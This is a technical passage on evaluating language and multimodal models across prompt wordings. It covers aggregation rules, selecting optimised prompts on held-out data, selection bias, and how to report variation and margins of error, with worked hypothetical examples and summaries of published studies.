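All scores in this formula are between 0 and 1. The term in the outer brackets reduces the combined score when the average is far below the maximum. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B tied for first place with a best score of 0.74, but its average was 0.17. Its combined score is therefore 0.74 × 0.43, or about 0.32.

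The hypothetical models have nearly equal combined scores, 0.7029 for X and 0.7030 for Y. Under this formula, Y's higher best score just makes up for its inconsistency, but a user might give consistency more or less weight. Reporting the maximum and the average separately is safer.

### Leaving out extreme scores

The trimmed mean averages a model's scores over most prompts but leaves out the extremes. Ismithdeen and colleagues chose it because carefully engineered prompts can boost a model's score and obscure how it usually performs. For the 59 prompts on MMMU-Pro, they drop each model's six highest and six lowest scores.

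The choice between one prompt and a trimmed mean changes the order of the two proprietary models. On MMMU-Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro leads GPT-4o by 4.8 points with the baseline prompt, but GPT-4o leads by 0.8 points on the trimmed mean.

Trimming limits the effect of unsuitable prompts, such as the careless-student persona, but it can discard useful evidence. For GPT-4o on MMMU-Pro, it removes the six highest scores, which probably include all five from prompts that let the model reason. Trimming can also remove different prompts for different models, so their trimmed means may not cover the same prompts. If a prompt sets a different task, the evaluator should exclude it for every model before testing.

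With only a few prompts, trimming can easily change the winner. If the evaluator drops the highest and lowest score of each hypothetical model, Y averages 70.3 and X 70.0. Y also has the higher median, 72 to 70.

In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) prefer to estimate the whole distribution of scores across prompts. They interpret the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, the median as typical performance, and the 5th percentile as what a user with little experience of writing prompts might get. If the set of prompts is large, these percentiles depend less on a single extreme prompt than the maximum and minimum do.

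This interpretation assumes that the set resembles what those users would write. Researchers' paraphrases are usually complete, fluent instructions, while Šekrst and Karlić found that real users increasingly write fragments. An inexperienced user might therefore get results below the 5th percentile.

### Who chooses the prompts and their weights

An ordinary average gives every prompt the same weight, but some prompts may deserve more weight than others. The general formula is:

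weighted average = Σ_p w_p s(m, p), where the weights w_p add up to 1

The weights alone can decide which model wins. On MMMU-Pro, InternVL2.5-38B leads GPT-4o by 5.8 points with the letter-only baseline and trails it by 8.5 with the last-line prompt. GPT-4o wins a weighted average of these two prompts only if the last-line prompt has more than about 41% of the weight. An evaluator can also change the weights unintentionally by including several versions of the same prompt. Adding two near-copies of prompt 1 with the same scores to the hypothetical set would raise Y's average to 70.4 and put it ahead of X's.

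Someone who controls the prompts can manipulate how models rank. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tested six text embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for purposes such as search. They used about 40 prompts for each of 11 tasks. When they gave one model its best prompts and the others their worst, any of the six could come first. Developers can choose their rivals' prompts in their own announcements, though not on a public leaderboard. But even when the other models kept their default prompts, one model rose from fifth place to third by using its best ones.

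The bias may be unintentional because, as Kostiuk and Enevoldsen point out, a developer may report the prompt that worked best during development. For most of the models they tested, the published score was higher than the median score across the prompts in the study.

A similar problem affects leaderboards on which people vote for the better of two responses. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) found that adding selected prompts could move a model up by as many as 15 places, as when Hungarian prompts raised one model from 33rd to 18th. The added prompts were different questions rather than rewordings, but they show how much a ranking can depend on who supplies the prompts.

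Cao and colleagues found very few prompts that are bad for every model, so removing them isn't enough to make a set of prompts fair. Even three Llama models had the same worst wording for only about 2% of requests.

Ideally, someone with no stake in the result chooses the prompts and publishes them with their weights before testing. If the comparison is for a particular service, the weights can come from a sample of its users' requests. Otherwise, the evaluator can divide the weight equally among kinds of prompts, such as those that ask for only a letter and those that allow reasoning, and then equally among the prompts of each kind. Sixteen letter-only prompts would then count no more in total than five that allow reasoning.

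Evaluators can generate the paraphrases automatically. Mizrahi and colleagues found that model rankings barely changed when people removed the incorrect paraphrases from an automatically generated set. Their tasks were text-only, however, so evaluators of multimodal models still need to check that each paraphrase is about the same thing in the image.

### Choosing a rule for the purpose

A company that will write its own template should compare models on their best prompts, putting similar effort into finding each one and then testing them on new questions. If Y still scores 74% on those questions, it is the better choice. If customers will write the whole prompt themselves, an average weighted by the kinds of prompts they use is more informative. The company may also want to check the worst case if failures would be serious. X does better on both measures. A shared prompt is the right test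 if the company will use an existing template without adapting it to the model.

For ranking research models, an average over a published set of prompts is usually the best choice, because it depends less on one lucky prompt or on how hard each developer searched for a good one. Researchers should still report the best scores, since one awkward answer format can lower a capable model's average. If model X has the higher average but model Y has the higher best score, they should report that Y can reach a higher score and that X depends less on the prompt, because a single ranking would omit this difference.

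A test for a dangerous capability should use the best prompt the evaluator can find. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores above 73% on a test of knowledge useful for making biological weapons. Both hypothetical models average below this limit, but Y exceeds it with prompt 1. Someone who wants to misuse the model has a strong reason to keep trying prompts, so Xie and colleagues' assumption about users is much more plausible here. If that person can recognise a correct answer, even the best result for each item matters, because one successful wording is enough.

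The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that evaluators can underestimate a model through poor capability elicitation, the process of adjusting prompts and settings to find out what a model can do. It suggests that evaluators who want to measure the upper limit of a capability may need to adjust prompts to reduce refusals or help the model understand the task.

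The network also suggests "worst-case statistics" for risk assessment. Evaluators could easily misapply this term to dangerous capabilities, where the worst case for the public is the model's highest score. An evaluator who took the lowest score instead would find 60% for Y and 69% for X, and would wrongly conclude that Y was safer. Even a highest score below the limit offers only partial reassurance, because an untried prompt might produce a score above it.

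## Selecting prompts on held-out data

When evaluators compare models on their best prompts, they should choose the prompts and score the models on different questions. The prompt that scores best in a search does so partly because it happens to suit the questions used, and that advantage won't carry over to new ones. Evaluators can split the benchmark into held-out data, which they use only to choose the prompt, and test items, which they use only for the final score.

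For a benchmark with 1,000 questions, the procedure could look like this:

1. Split the questions at random before running any model, for example into 200 held-out questions and 800 test questions. Keep questions about the same image in the same part.
2. Fix the search in advance: the candidate prompts or the program that writes them, the number of candidates, the number of held-out questions for each, and the rule for choosing a winner. Use the same search for every model.
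3. Run the search on the held-out questions and choose a prompt for each model.
4. Freeze the prompt, the settings and the scoring method. Check that the prompt still sets the same task and doesn't supply any answers.
5. Run the frozen prompt once on the test questions, together with the original prompt, and report both scores.

It is easy to get the last step wrong. If the score is disappointing and the evaluator tries the runner-up prompt on the test questions too, the evaluator is now using those questions to select a prompt.

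*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that splitting the data keeps the choice of prompt from biasing the estimate of how well that prompt works. The split is needed even though the model's parameters never change and it can't memorise the held-out questions.

### How much luck adds to the best score

Suppose an evaluator tries 48 prompts on 20 questions, and the model's true accuracy is 60% with every one of them. Each score has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20) ≈ 0.11, or 11 points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of 48 scores will on average be 2.23 standard errors above the true value:

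0.60 + 2.23 × 0.11 ≈ 0.84

The best prompt appears to raise accuracy by 24 points, although all 48 are equally good. With 200 questions, the standard error is 3.5 points and the best prompt appears to score about 68%. (The normal approximation is slightly off for 20 questions. An exact calculation gives 83% instead of 84%.)

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) estimates the multiplier as √(2 ln K), where K is the number of prompts. For 48 prompts, this gives 2.78 instead of 2.23, and an apparent score of about 90%. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) points out that the formula is accurate only for very large K.

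Real errors aren't independent, because every prompt gets the same questions. If the 20 questions happen to be easy, all 48 scores rise together, which doesn't help any one prompt to win. Selection can exploit only the luck that differs between prompts. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two prompts and κ is the multiplier, the apparent score of the best prompt is:

apparent score ≈ p + κ × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √(1 − ρ)

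Here are the results for 48 prompts with a true accuracy of 60%:

| Correlation between prompts' errors | 20 questions | 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 65% |
| 0.8 | 71% | 63% |

The luck that all prompts share is still in the score, but it is as likely to lower it as to raise it.

Searching the same number of prompts for each model doesn't make a comparison fair if the evaluator reports the scores from the search. Suppose two models both have a true accuracy of 60%, but one answers more consistently across prompts, with a correlation of 0.8 between prompts compared with 0.5 for the other. If the evaluator tries 48 prompts on 20 questions and reports each model's best score, the less consistent model appears to lead by 77% to 71%. Scoring the selected prompts on separate test items removes this advantage.

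### Selection error in real searches

Hu and Tang measured the error in October 2026. Small Qwen2.5 models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions for text tasks and kept any rewrite that scored higher. When the models used 16 questions to choose between rewrites, their final score on those questions was 13 to 20 points higher than their accuracy on 600 new ones. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

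Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a published optimiser in which a language model studies failures and rewrites the prompt. These are its average gains for Qwen3.5-4B, in points, when it chose between prompts on 16 questions:

| Task | Gain on the 16 questions | Gain on 600 new questions |
|---|---|---|
| TREC, sorting questions by type | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77, sorting bank customers' requests | 18.8 | 1.2 |
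| GSM8K, school mathematics | 6.2 | −0.9 |

The apparent gain on GSM8K is one extra correct answer out of 16. On TREC, the search found a much better prompt but made the improvement look twice as large as it was.

The size of an apparent gain is a poor guide to whether it is real, unless one also knows how many candidates the search tried and on how many questions. Giummarra and colleagues used two optimisers to improve DeepSeek V4 Flash's instructions for competition mathematics, and both reported a gain of 6.0 points:

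| Optimiser | Candidates | Questions for choosing | Typical gain from luck alone | Gain on 250 test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillOpt | 20 | 50 | 6.2 | 0.4 |
| GEPA | 3 | 100 | 1.9 | 4.4 |

(SkillOpt's figures are for accuracy alone. GEPA's are for a score that also counts formatting and completed calls.)

To estimate the gain from luck, Giummarra and colleagues took the differences between the new and original prompts on each question, centred them on zero and gave them random signs. They kept the best of either 20 or three such sets, repeated this 20,000 times and took the median of the results. The simulation treats candidate prompts as independent, so it probably overstates the effect of luck. The check still takes little compute, and an evaluator can run it before using any test questions.

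### TP-Eval's search

Xie and colleagues used their method, TP-Eval, to customise prompts for three open multimodal models. They tried 48 prompts on MMT-Bench's validation set, which has only about 20 questions per task, so their situation was close to the one in the first calculation above.

Each round of the search has four steps:

1. **Scoring.** The tested model answers the roughly 20 questions with a candidate prompt. GPT-4o mini extracts the chosen options, which gives the accuracy a.
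2. **Comparison with the original.** BERT, an older language model, turns the candidate and the original prompt into lists of numbers. The cosine similarity of the two lists is s.
3. **Error analysis.** GPT-4o mini looks at the wrong answers, the images and the correct answers, and writes an explanation of what may have gone wrong.
4. **Rewriting.** GPT-4o mini receives the eight best prompts so far, with their scores and error analyses, and writes three new ones. It may edit only a limited number of words, and the limit shrinks as the search goes on.

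The score that ranks the prompts is:

c = αa + (1 − α)s

The weight α is 0.8 during the search. After 16 rounds of three prompts, the method ranks all the prompts again with α = 0.6, which gives similarity to the original more weight. (The method section of the paper says that the final weight is higher, but the reported settings and results show that it is lower.) Two hypothetical prompts show what this can change:

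| Prompt | a | s | c with α = 0.8 | c with α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extensive rewrite | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Small edit | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

The extensive rewrite ranks above the small edit during the search but below it in the final ranking. The rewrite's accuracy advantage is only two correct answers on 20 questions, so it makes sense to discount it. Xie and colleagues found that keeping the weight at 0.8 led to overfitting, meaning the chosen prompts suited the 20 questions better than the test questions. All three models did best with a final weight between 0.5 and 0.6. If the researchers compared these weights on the test questions, that comparison may have reintroduced a little selection error.

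The similarity term limits how far a prompt can drift, but the task can still change. For example, adding "not" can reverse a question while barely changing its similarity score.

### What the customised prompts achieved

LLaVA-1.5 gained four points on the test questions. Its scores rose by an average of 25.1% on 32 tasks and fell by about 6% on six others. These percentages must be relative changes, because a 25-point gain on 32 tasks would have raised the overall score by almost ten points.

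Selecting a prompt on 20 questions doesn't inflate the four-point gain, since the test questions were separate, but it can lead to a poor choice. Xie and colleagues partly blame the small validation sets for the six declines. Chance could also explain some of them, since a 6% relative fall from 50% accuracy is three points, or about five of a task's 180 test questions.

The search helped little on easy tasks such as visual recognition, where the models needed no clearer instructions, or on hard ones such as image retrieval. *Mind's Eye* (2026), a visual reasoning benchmark, also reports limited gains. Optimised prompts raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy by six to eight percentage points on four tasks, and the paper concludes that wording isn't the main obstacle. That may well be right about a single model's weaknesses, but a gain of this size could easily change the ranking of closely matched models.

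### Errors that a split can and cannot catch

An optimiser is given questions with their answers, so it can write the answers into the prompt. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), the search copied answers word for word. The separate test questions revealed this, because memorised answers don't help with questions about other topics.

Splitting the data helps less when both parts of the benchmark share a flaw. The TP-Eval prompt that defined option A as normal and option B as abnormal did better than the one from the full method. If A usually meant "normal" in both parts of the data, such a prompt would score higher on the test questions too. Rotating the options in the test would reveal the problem, as would reading the prompt before finalizing it.

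### Whether an optimised prompt suits other models

The case for searching for prompts separately for each model depends on how specific the resulting prompts are to that model. Xie and colleagues found that each model performed best with prompts from its own search, and that prompts found for another model could even hurt performance.

Medical imaging provides a counterexample. *Ranking-PE* (2026) searched for prompts that help a model recognise three conditions on chest X-rays, then gave MedGemma-4B's prompts to a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

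| Prompt for Qwen3-VL-8B | Average AUROC | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.0 | 55.9 |
| Optimised for MedGemma-4B | 70.2 | 62.6 |
| Optimised for Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8 | 68.6 |

The borrowed prompts improved Qwen's AUROC, but by less than half as much as Qwen's own prompts did. If an evaluator had optimised prompts for MedGemma and used them for both models, Qwen would have improved but still been at a disadvantage.

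A model can appear to do better with its own prompt partly because of selection error. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) tried about 100 grammar-correction prompts per model, then tested each model's best prompt on all four models. Each model usually did best with its own prompt, although a prompt chosen for Gemini also raised Claude's score from 57.56 to 58.36. But the study used the same development set to choose the prompts and to compare them. Each prompt therefore had an advantage on the model it was chosen for, because it had been selected by its score on those same examples. A fair test of whether prompts transfer between models needs examples that weren't used to choose them.

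### Choosing with only a few examples

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, asked how well an evaluator can choose a prompt without a large held-out set. They had nine text-only models, including GPT-3, complete 41 kinds of factual statement, such as where a person was born. For each kind, they had about 12 prompts on average and only five labelled examples.

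The researchers tested cross-validation, among other methods. They put four of the five examples in the prompt, checked how much probability the model gave the correct answer to the fifth, and repeated this with each example in turn. The prompts chosen this way were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best available ones, and closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best. With the largest GPT-3 model, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. Using more examples, up to 40, didn't consistently help the models they tried it on.

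The 5-to-7-point gap is probably overstated, because Perez and colleagues appear to have picked the best prompts by their accuracy on the same 120 test examples used to score them. This would inflate the best prompts' accuracy, which the paper uses as its benchmark for good selection. The low success rate is still a reason to be cautious about selecting prompts on small samples.

TP-Eval made progress with 20 examples, while 40 were not enough here, probably because the differences between prompts were larger in TP-Eval. Some of MMT-Bench's original prompts worked very badly for LLaVA-1.5, which always answered "Yes" to one of them. Twenty questions are enough to detect an improvement of 25 points, but not to tell a good prompt from one that is three points better.

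Perez and colleagues also criticise published results that don't count the examples used for tuning. CLIP's developers reported its accuracy on ImageNet, a large image classification benchmark, as "zero-shot", meaning without examples of the task, although they had tuned the prompts and category names on ImageNet's training set of 1.28 million images. They reported a 5% gain in accuracy from the prompts alone. Perez and colleagues recommend reporting every prompt considered, counting all examples that influenced any choice, and ideally running the final test only once.

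### How to divide a benchmark

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes tuning on the evaluation data as "one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation". In addition to a small exploratory set, it recommends using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation, with no overlap.

Those proportions suit an evaluator who wants to find out how well one model can do, but they leave little data for comparing models. Here are the standard errors of a final score near 60% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions:

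| Questions for choosing the prompt | Test questions | Standard error of the final score |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 250 | 3.1 points |
| 200 | 800 | 1.7 points |

For a single MMT-Bench task with 200 questions, a 75/25 split between tuning and testing would leave 50 test questions, giving a standard error of about 7 points. TP-Eval instead uses a tenth of the data for tuning and most of it for testing. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the tuning set matters more.

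If a benchmark is too small for either split, an evaluator can choose a prompt on one half of the questions and score it on the other, then swap the halves and average the two scores. Every question then contributes to the final score, but is scored only with a prompt chosen without using that question. The two halves may lead to different prompts, so the average describes the search procedure rather than one particular prompt.

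Another option is to keep the search as it is and check the result on a small set of fresh questions. Hu and Tang found that 64 questions were enough to remove the average bias from a reported gain. Individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, so this check can reveal a large exaggeration but can't show which of two close models is better.

### Leaderboards with optimised prompts

Aali and colleagues combined DSPy, a library for optimising prompts, with HELM, an established framework for testing language models. They used five prompting methods: HELM's usual prompt, a plain DSPy version, a step-by-step version, and two automatic searches called BFRS and MIPROv2. When each model used its best method, the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. Three of the changes involved these pairs:

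| Benchmark | Model | HELM's usual prompt | Best of five methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | o3 Mini | 77.1 | 78.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3 | 80.6 |
| GSM8K | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84.0 | 84.2 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4o | 81.1 | 90.7 |
| MedCalc-Bench | o3 Mini | 34.0 | 34.7 |
| MedCalc-Bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.0 | 35.3 |

Neither automatic search used the test questions. But the "best of five" column reports the highest of each model's five test scores, which reintroduces a small selection error. Aali and colleagues could have avoided this by also choosing each model's method on the validation questions.

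The margin of error matters most for MedCalc-Bench, a set of medical calculations, where Claude's 0.6-point lead over o3 Mini is well within it. If both models use BFRS, o3 Mini leads. The changes on MMLU-Pro and GSM8K are more convincing because Claude and GPT-4o stay ahead in these pairs with the step-by-step prompt and with both searches.

A prompt search can also lower a model's score, as happened with Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU-Pro. MIPROv2 had only 35 validation questions, and the prompt it chose scored 56.5%, compared with 64.7% for HELM's usual prompt and 68.5% for the step-by-step version. With so few questions, the standard error of a validation score is about 8 points, so the chosen prompt may have done well in validation by chance, though the paper doesn't establish the cause.

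### Equal search budgets

Aali and colleagues warn that optimised prompts could encourage developers to game leaderboards unless evaluators report how much searching they did. The amount of searching depends on at least the number of prompts and the number of questions used to test each one. With 960 model calls, an evaluator can test 48 prompts on 20 questions or five prompts on 192. Trying more prompts raises the chance that a very good one is among them, but testing each on fewer questions makes that prompt harder to identify.

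Hu and Tang's results don't settle whether it is better to use more validation questions or to try more candidate prompts. GEPA found equally good prompts with 16 and 256 validation questions when the total number of calls was the same, because the smaller set let it try many more candidates. MIPROv2, which chose from a largely fixed pool, gained 11.4 points on TREC with 256 questions and 5.8 with 16, but the larger set required 16 times as many calls. A fair comparison of models depends mainly on giving every model the same number of questions and candidates.

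Two recent studies of multimodal models follow this principle. *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) gives every model 20 search steps and the same 150 training and 150 validation examples per benchmark. *Prompt Triage* (2025) searches for prompts on 500 training examples from each medical imaging task and scores them on separate test sets. It repeats each search with three different draws of training examples and averages the results, which reduces the influence of one lucky search. The test sets can still be too small. Two of them have only 104 images each, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

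The budget for prompt selection should also include human effort. If an evaluator rewrites one model's prompt by hand after a failed search, they should put the same effort into every other model's prompt.

### An optimiser related to one of the models

A language model may write prompts that suit some of the tested models better than others. In *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?*, Qwen3.5-9B writes the prompts for four models, at least two of which are also Qwen models. It might write in a style that other Qwen models follow more easily. TP-Eval avoided this problem because GPT-4o mini wrote the prompts and none of the three tested models came from OpenAI.

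Sadjoli and colleagues used GPT-4o to guide the search for all five of their models, and on two datasets it also judged the answers. They kept the models anonymous, but the details of Model A (a closed multimodal model from 2024 with a 128,000-token context and knowledge up to October 2023) fit GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini. There is little sign that this helped it. After the instructions were tuned, Model A came first on only one of the seven datasets with usable scores. That dataset was one of the two that GPT-4o judged, but it had just 61 test questions and the lead was under a point. (The eighth dataset, MMLU, is unusable here because its tuned scores in the paper are identical to those for GSM8K.)

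An evaluator can test for such favouritism by repeating the search with an optimiser from an unrelated developer. If the ranking changes, the evaluator should report both results.

The study also broke the basic rule on one of its datasets. The Text-to-SQL task, which turns business questions into structured database requests, had only 56 examples. Sadjoli and colleagues used all 56 for the test and drew 47 training and seven validation examples from the same 56. Model E's score rose from 62.5% to 72.6%, which moved it from fourth place to first. Some of that improvement may be real, since the model's original answers sometimes contained extra text that the scoring program rejected. The test can't show how much, because nearly all of its questions had already influenced the prompt.

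### When the answers are secret

Some benchmarks keep their test answers private, which stops anyone from tuning prompts on them directly. Evaluators can choose a prompt using the published validation questions, then submit it unchanged for scoring. Repeated submissions weaken this protection, because a developer who submits 48 prompts and reports the best one has used the test to select a prompt without seeing the answers.

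Statistical corrections may help when separate questions are scarce. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) confirms that the best score from a search overstates performance more as the number of prompts grows, and proposes a method, SIREN, for estimating performance on fresh data. Hu and Tang note that SIREN still uses data splits and depends on assumptions about the search, such as a fixed shortlist of candidates.

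If a task has no published answers at all, TP-Eval offers a variant that shows the optimiser successful rewrites from other tasks and asks for something similar. Xie and colleagues tested it on three tasks with LLaVA-1.5:

| Task | Original prompt | Rewritten without answers | Rewritten with about 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helmet detection | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Emotion in artworks | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
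| Similarities between pictures | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.52 |

The variant achieves much of the gain on two of the three tasks, but Xie and colleagues chose all three from the 32 tasks where they already knew a better prompt would help LLaVA-1.5. On a new task, an evaluator wouldn't know whether the original prompt was the problem, and without any answers couldn't check whether the rewritten prompt was better.

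## Measuring and reporting variation across prompts

Choosing a prompt on held-out data gives a fair score for that prompt, but it doesn't show how much the score would change with another one. To measure that, an evaluator has to run several prompts and summarise the results. For example, suppose the hypothetical models X and Y answer the same questions with five equivalent prompts. X scores 70, 69, 71, 70 and 70%, and Y scores 74, 73, 66, 60 and 72%.

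### What each measure leaves out

In the formulas below, s_p is the score with prompt p, s̄ is the average score and K is the number of prompts.

| Measure | Formula | X | Y | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | max s_p − min s_p | 2 | 14 | Every score between the two extremes |
| Standard deviation | √(Σ(s_p − s̄)² / (K − 1)) | 0.7 | 5.9 | Whether one bad prompt or several mediocre ones caused it |
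| Trimmed mean | average without the highest and lowest score | 70.0 | 70.3 | The variation itself |

The range of a model's scores tends to grow with the number of prompts. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points, the expected range is about 7 points for five prompts, 11 for 20 and 15 for 100. Ranges from studies with different numbers of prompts are therefore not comparable.

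The standard deviation doesn't have this problem, but a few prompts give only a rough estimate of it. An estimate of 3 points from five prompts is compatible with a true value between 1.8 and 8.6. With 20 prompts, the interval narrows to between 2.3 and 4.4.

All three measures use overall scores, so they can't show how many individual answers changed. Y scored 74% with prompt 1 and 72% with prompt 5. Anywhere from 2% to 54% of the questions could have switched between right and wrong, because gains and losses cancel out. Consistency between two prompts p and q answers this question. For one item it is:

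consistency = 1 if answer(p) = answer(q), otherwise 0

The average over all items is the share of answers that stay the same. With only two prompts, this is one minus the flip rate. Consistency does not measure accuracy. Yorke recommends reporting the overall score and the changes on individual items, and comparing each change of set-up with a repeat run of the original set-up.

For rankings, the usual measure is Kendall's τ:

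τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

With two models, τ can only be 1 or −1. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, use a more informative measure for a single pair. They count the set-ups each model wins and divide the smaller count by the total number of set-ups. X beats Y with two of the five prompts, so the result is 2/5 = 0.4. A value of 0 means the order never reverses, and 0.5 is the maximum. The measure ignores the size of the lead, so a reversal by a tenth of a point counts as much as one by ten points.

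Li and colleagues tested three open text-only models on five safety and bias benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the rank measure for one pair of models reached 0.48 across 48 combinations of prompt template, worked examples, sampling and scoring method. When they kept only the set-ups that score written answers, the highest value was 0.36. A rank measure can therefore mix the effects of the prompt and the scoring method unless the evaluator holds one of them constant.

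The top rank can also change often even when rank correlation is high. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) ranked prompts, not models, on different random samples of questions. Even with 200 questions, the prompt that won most often typically came first in no more than 60% of the tests.

When a decision depends on a threshold, the evaluator can calculate how often two randomly chosen prompts would lead to different decisions. If a share q of the prompts puts the model above the threshold, Li and colleagues' formula for this is:

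share of conflicting pairs = 2K/(K − 1) × q(1 − q)

Y exceeds a limit of 73% with one prompt out of five, so 40% of the pairs of prompts conflict.

### Correcting for chance

Averaging such measures over several benchmarks raises another difficulty, because guessing earns more on some benchmarks than on others. In PARC, Schmalfuss and colleagues rescale accuracy and consistency. For a score s and an expected score r from random guessing:

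corrected score = (s − r)/(1 − r) if s ≥ r
corrected score = (s − r)/r if s < r

The rescaled score is 1 for a perfect result, 0 for random guessing and −1 for the worst possible result. In PARC's version of MMBench, questions have 3.7 options on average, and random guessing gets 27% right. An accuracy of 70% therefore becomes (0.70 − 0.27)/0.73 = 0.59. On a benchmark with two options per question, the same accuracy becomes (0.70 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.40.

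The correction also changes the apparent size of a prompt effect. A five-point drop lowers the corrected score by 0.07 on MMBench and by 0.10 on the two-option benchmark. On a single benchmark, the correction can't change the order of the models as long as the prompts don't change the answer options, because r is then the same for every model.

Correcting consistency for chance doesn't detect a model that ignores the question. A model that answers "A" to every item gives the same answers when the evaluator rewords the instruction, so its consistency is still 1 after the correction. Evaluators should therefore read consistency alongside accuracy.

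### Combining uncertainty from items and prompts

To make a margin of error cover the choice of prompts as well as the choice of items, the evaluator adds the two variances. For accuracy p on n items, averaged over K prompts with a standard deviation of σ between them:

95% margin ≈ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + σ²/K)

With 1,000 items, an accuracy of 0.70 and a prompt standard deviation of 3 points, this gives:

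| Prompts | Variance from items (points²) | Variance from prompts (points²) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 9.0 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 2.1 | 0.45 | 3.1 |

The usual calculation, which ignores variation across prompts, gives a margin of 2.8 points in every row. For an evaluator who uses one prompt, increasing the number of items from 1,000 to 10,000 only reduces the margin from 6.5 to 5.9 points. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) likewise argues that adding items does not reduce the variance that comes from an LLM judge favouring particular systems.

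*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that confidence intervals can be too narrow when evaluators ignore this variance. Messing had LLM judges use several prompts to score 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses. A 95% interval based on one judge and one prompt should contain the average over all judges and prompts about 95% of the time, but with random samples of 2,000 comparisons it did so only 78% of the time. Coverage was reasonable with samples of 100. It fell with more data because the intervals narrowed around the result from one arbitrary choice of judge and prompt.

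The calculation in the table depends on several assumptions:

- The prompts are a random sample from the kind of prompts the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about. A handful of convenient rewordings may not be.
- The items are independent. Ten questions about one image provide less information than ten questions about ten images.
- The evaluator knows the standard deviation of 3 points. If the estimate comes from the same five prompts, the margin should be wider.
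- Variation between items doesn't average out when the evaluator adds prompts. This makes the margins slightly too wide, because part of that variation is specific to a prompt or a run.

The first assumption also determines whether the prompt term belongs in the formula. If the claim is only about the average over five published prompts, no prompts are being sampled, so the term is left out and the margin is at most 2.8 points. The wider margin applies to a claim about other prompts of the same kind.

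Some of the observed spread between prompt scores comes from individual items switching between right and wrong by chance, rather than from a general effect of the prompts. Suppose that changing the prompt makes 20% of items switch, with gains and losses equally likely. With 100 items, this alone produces a standard deviation of about 3.2 points between prompt scores. With 1,000 items, it produces 1.0 point, so if the observed standard deviation is 3 points, the general prompt effect has a standard deviation of √(3² − 1²), or about 2.8 points.

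Messing's formula separates these sources. Without its terms for judges and temperature, the variance of an average over n items, K prompts and R runs of each is:

variance = σ²_item/n + σ²_prompt/K + σ²_item×prompt/(nK) + σ²_run/(nKR)

The item×prompt term covers the variation that arises when a prompt helps on some questions and hurts on others. An evaluator who runs everything once can't separate this term from random variation between runs, so *Ask Which, Not How Good* uses three runs.

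### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Margins for individual models are a poor guide to the difference between them. Here are two new hypothetical models, V and W, with margins that cover only the choice of prompts:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Average | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 70 | 66 | 74 | 68 | 72 | 70 | 3.9 |
| W | 67 | 64 | 71 | 65 | 68 | 67 | 3.4 |
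| V − W | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.9 |

The intervals for V and W overlap, but V wins with every prompt, and the interval for the difference runs from 2.1 to 3.9 points. Both models find the same prompts hard, so most of the variation disappears when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. (The multiplier is 2.78 instead of 1.96 because there are only five prompts.)

Pairing doesn't always narrow the interval. X leads Y by one point on average, but the difference has a margin of error of 7.8 points because Y's score changes with the prompt while X's barely moves. The evaluator therefore has no evidence that either model would lead on other prompts.

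The same logic applies to items. Suppose V and W score 70% and 67% on 1,000 questions with one prompt, and exactly one of them is right on 15% of the questions. The paired margin is 2.4 points. An evaluator who treated the scores as coming from separate sets of questions would calculate a margin of 4.1 points and conclude that the three-point lead might be chance.

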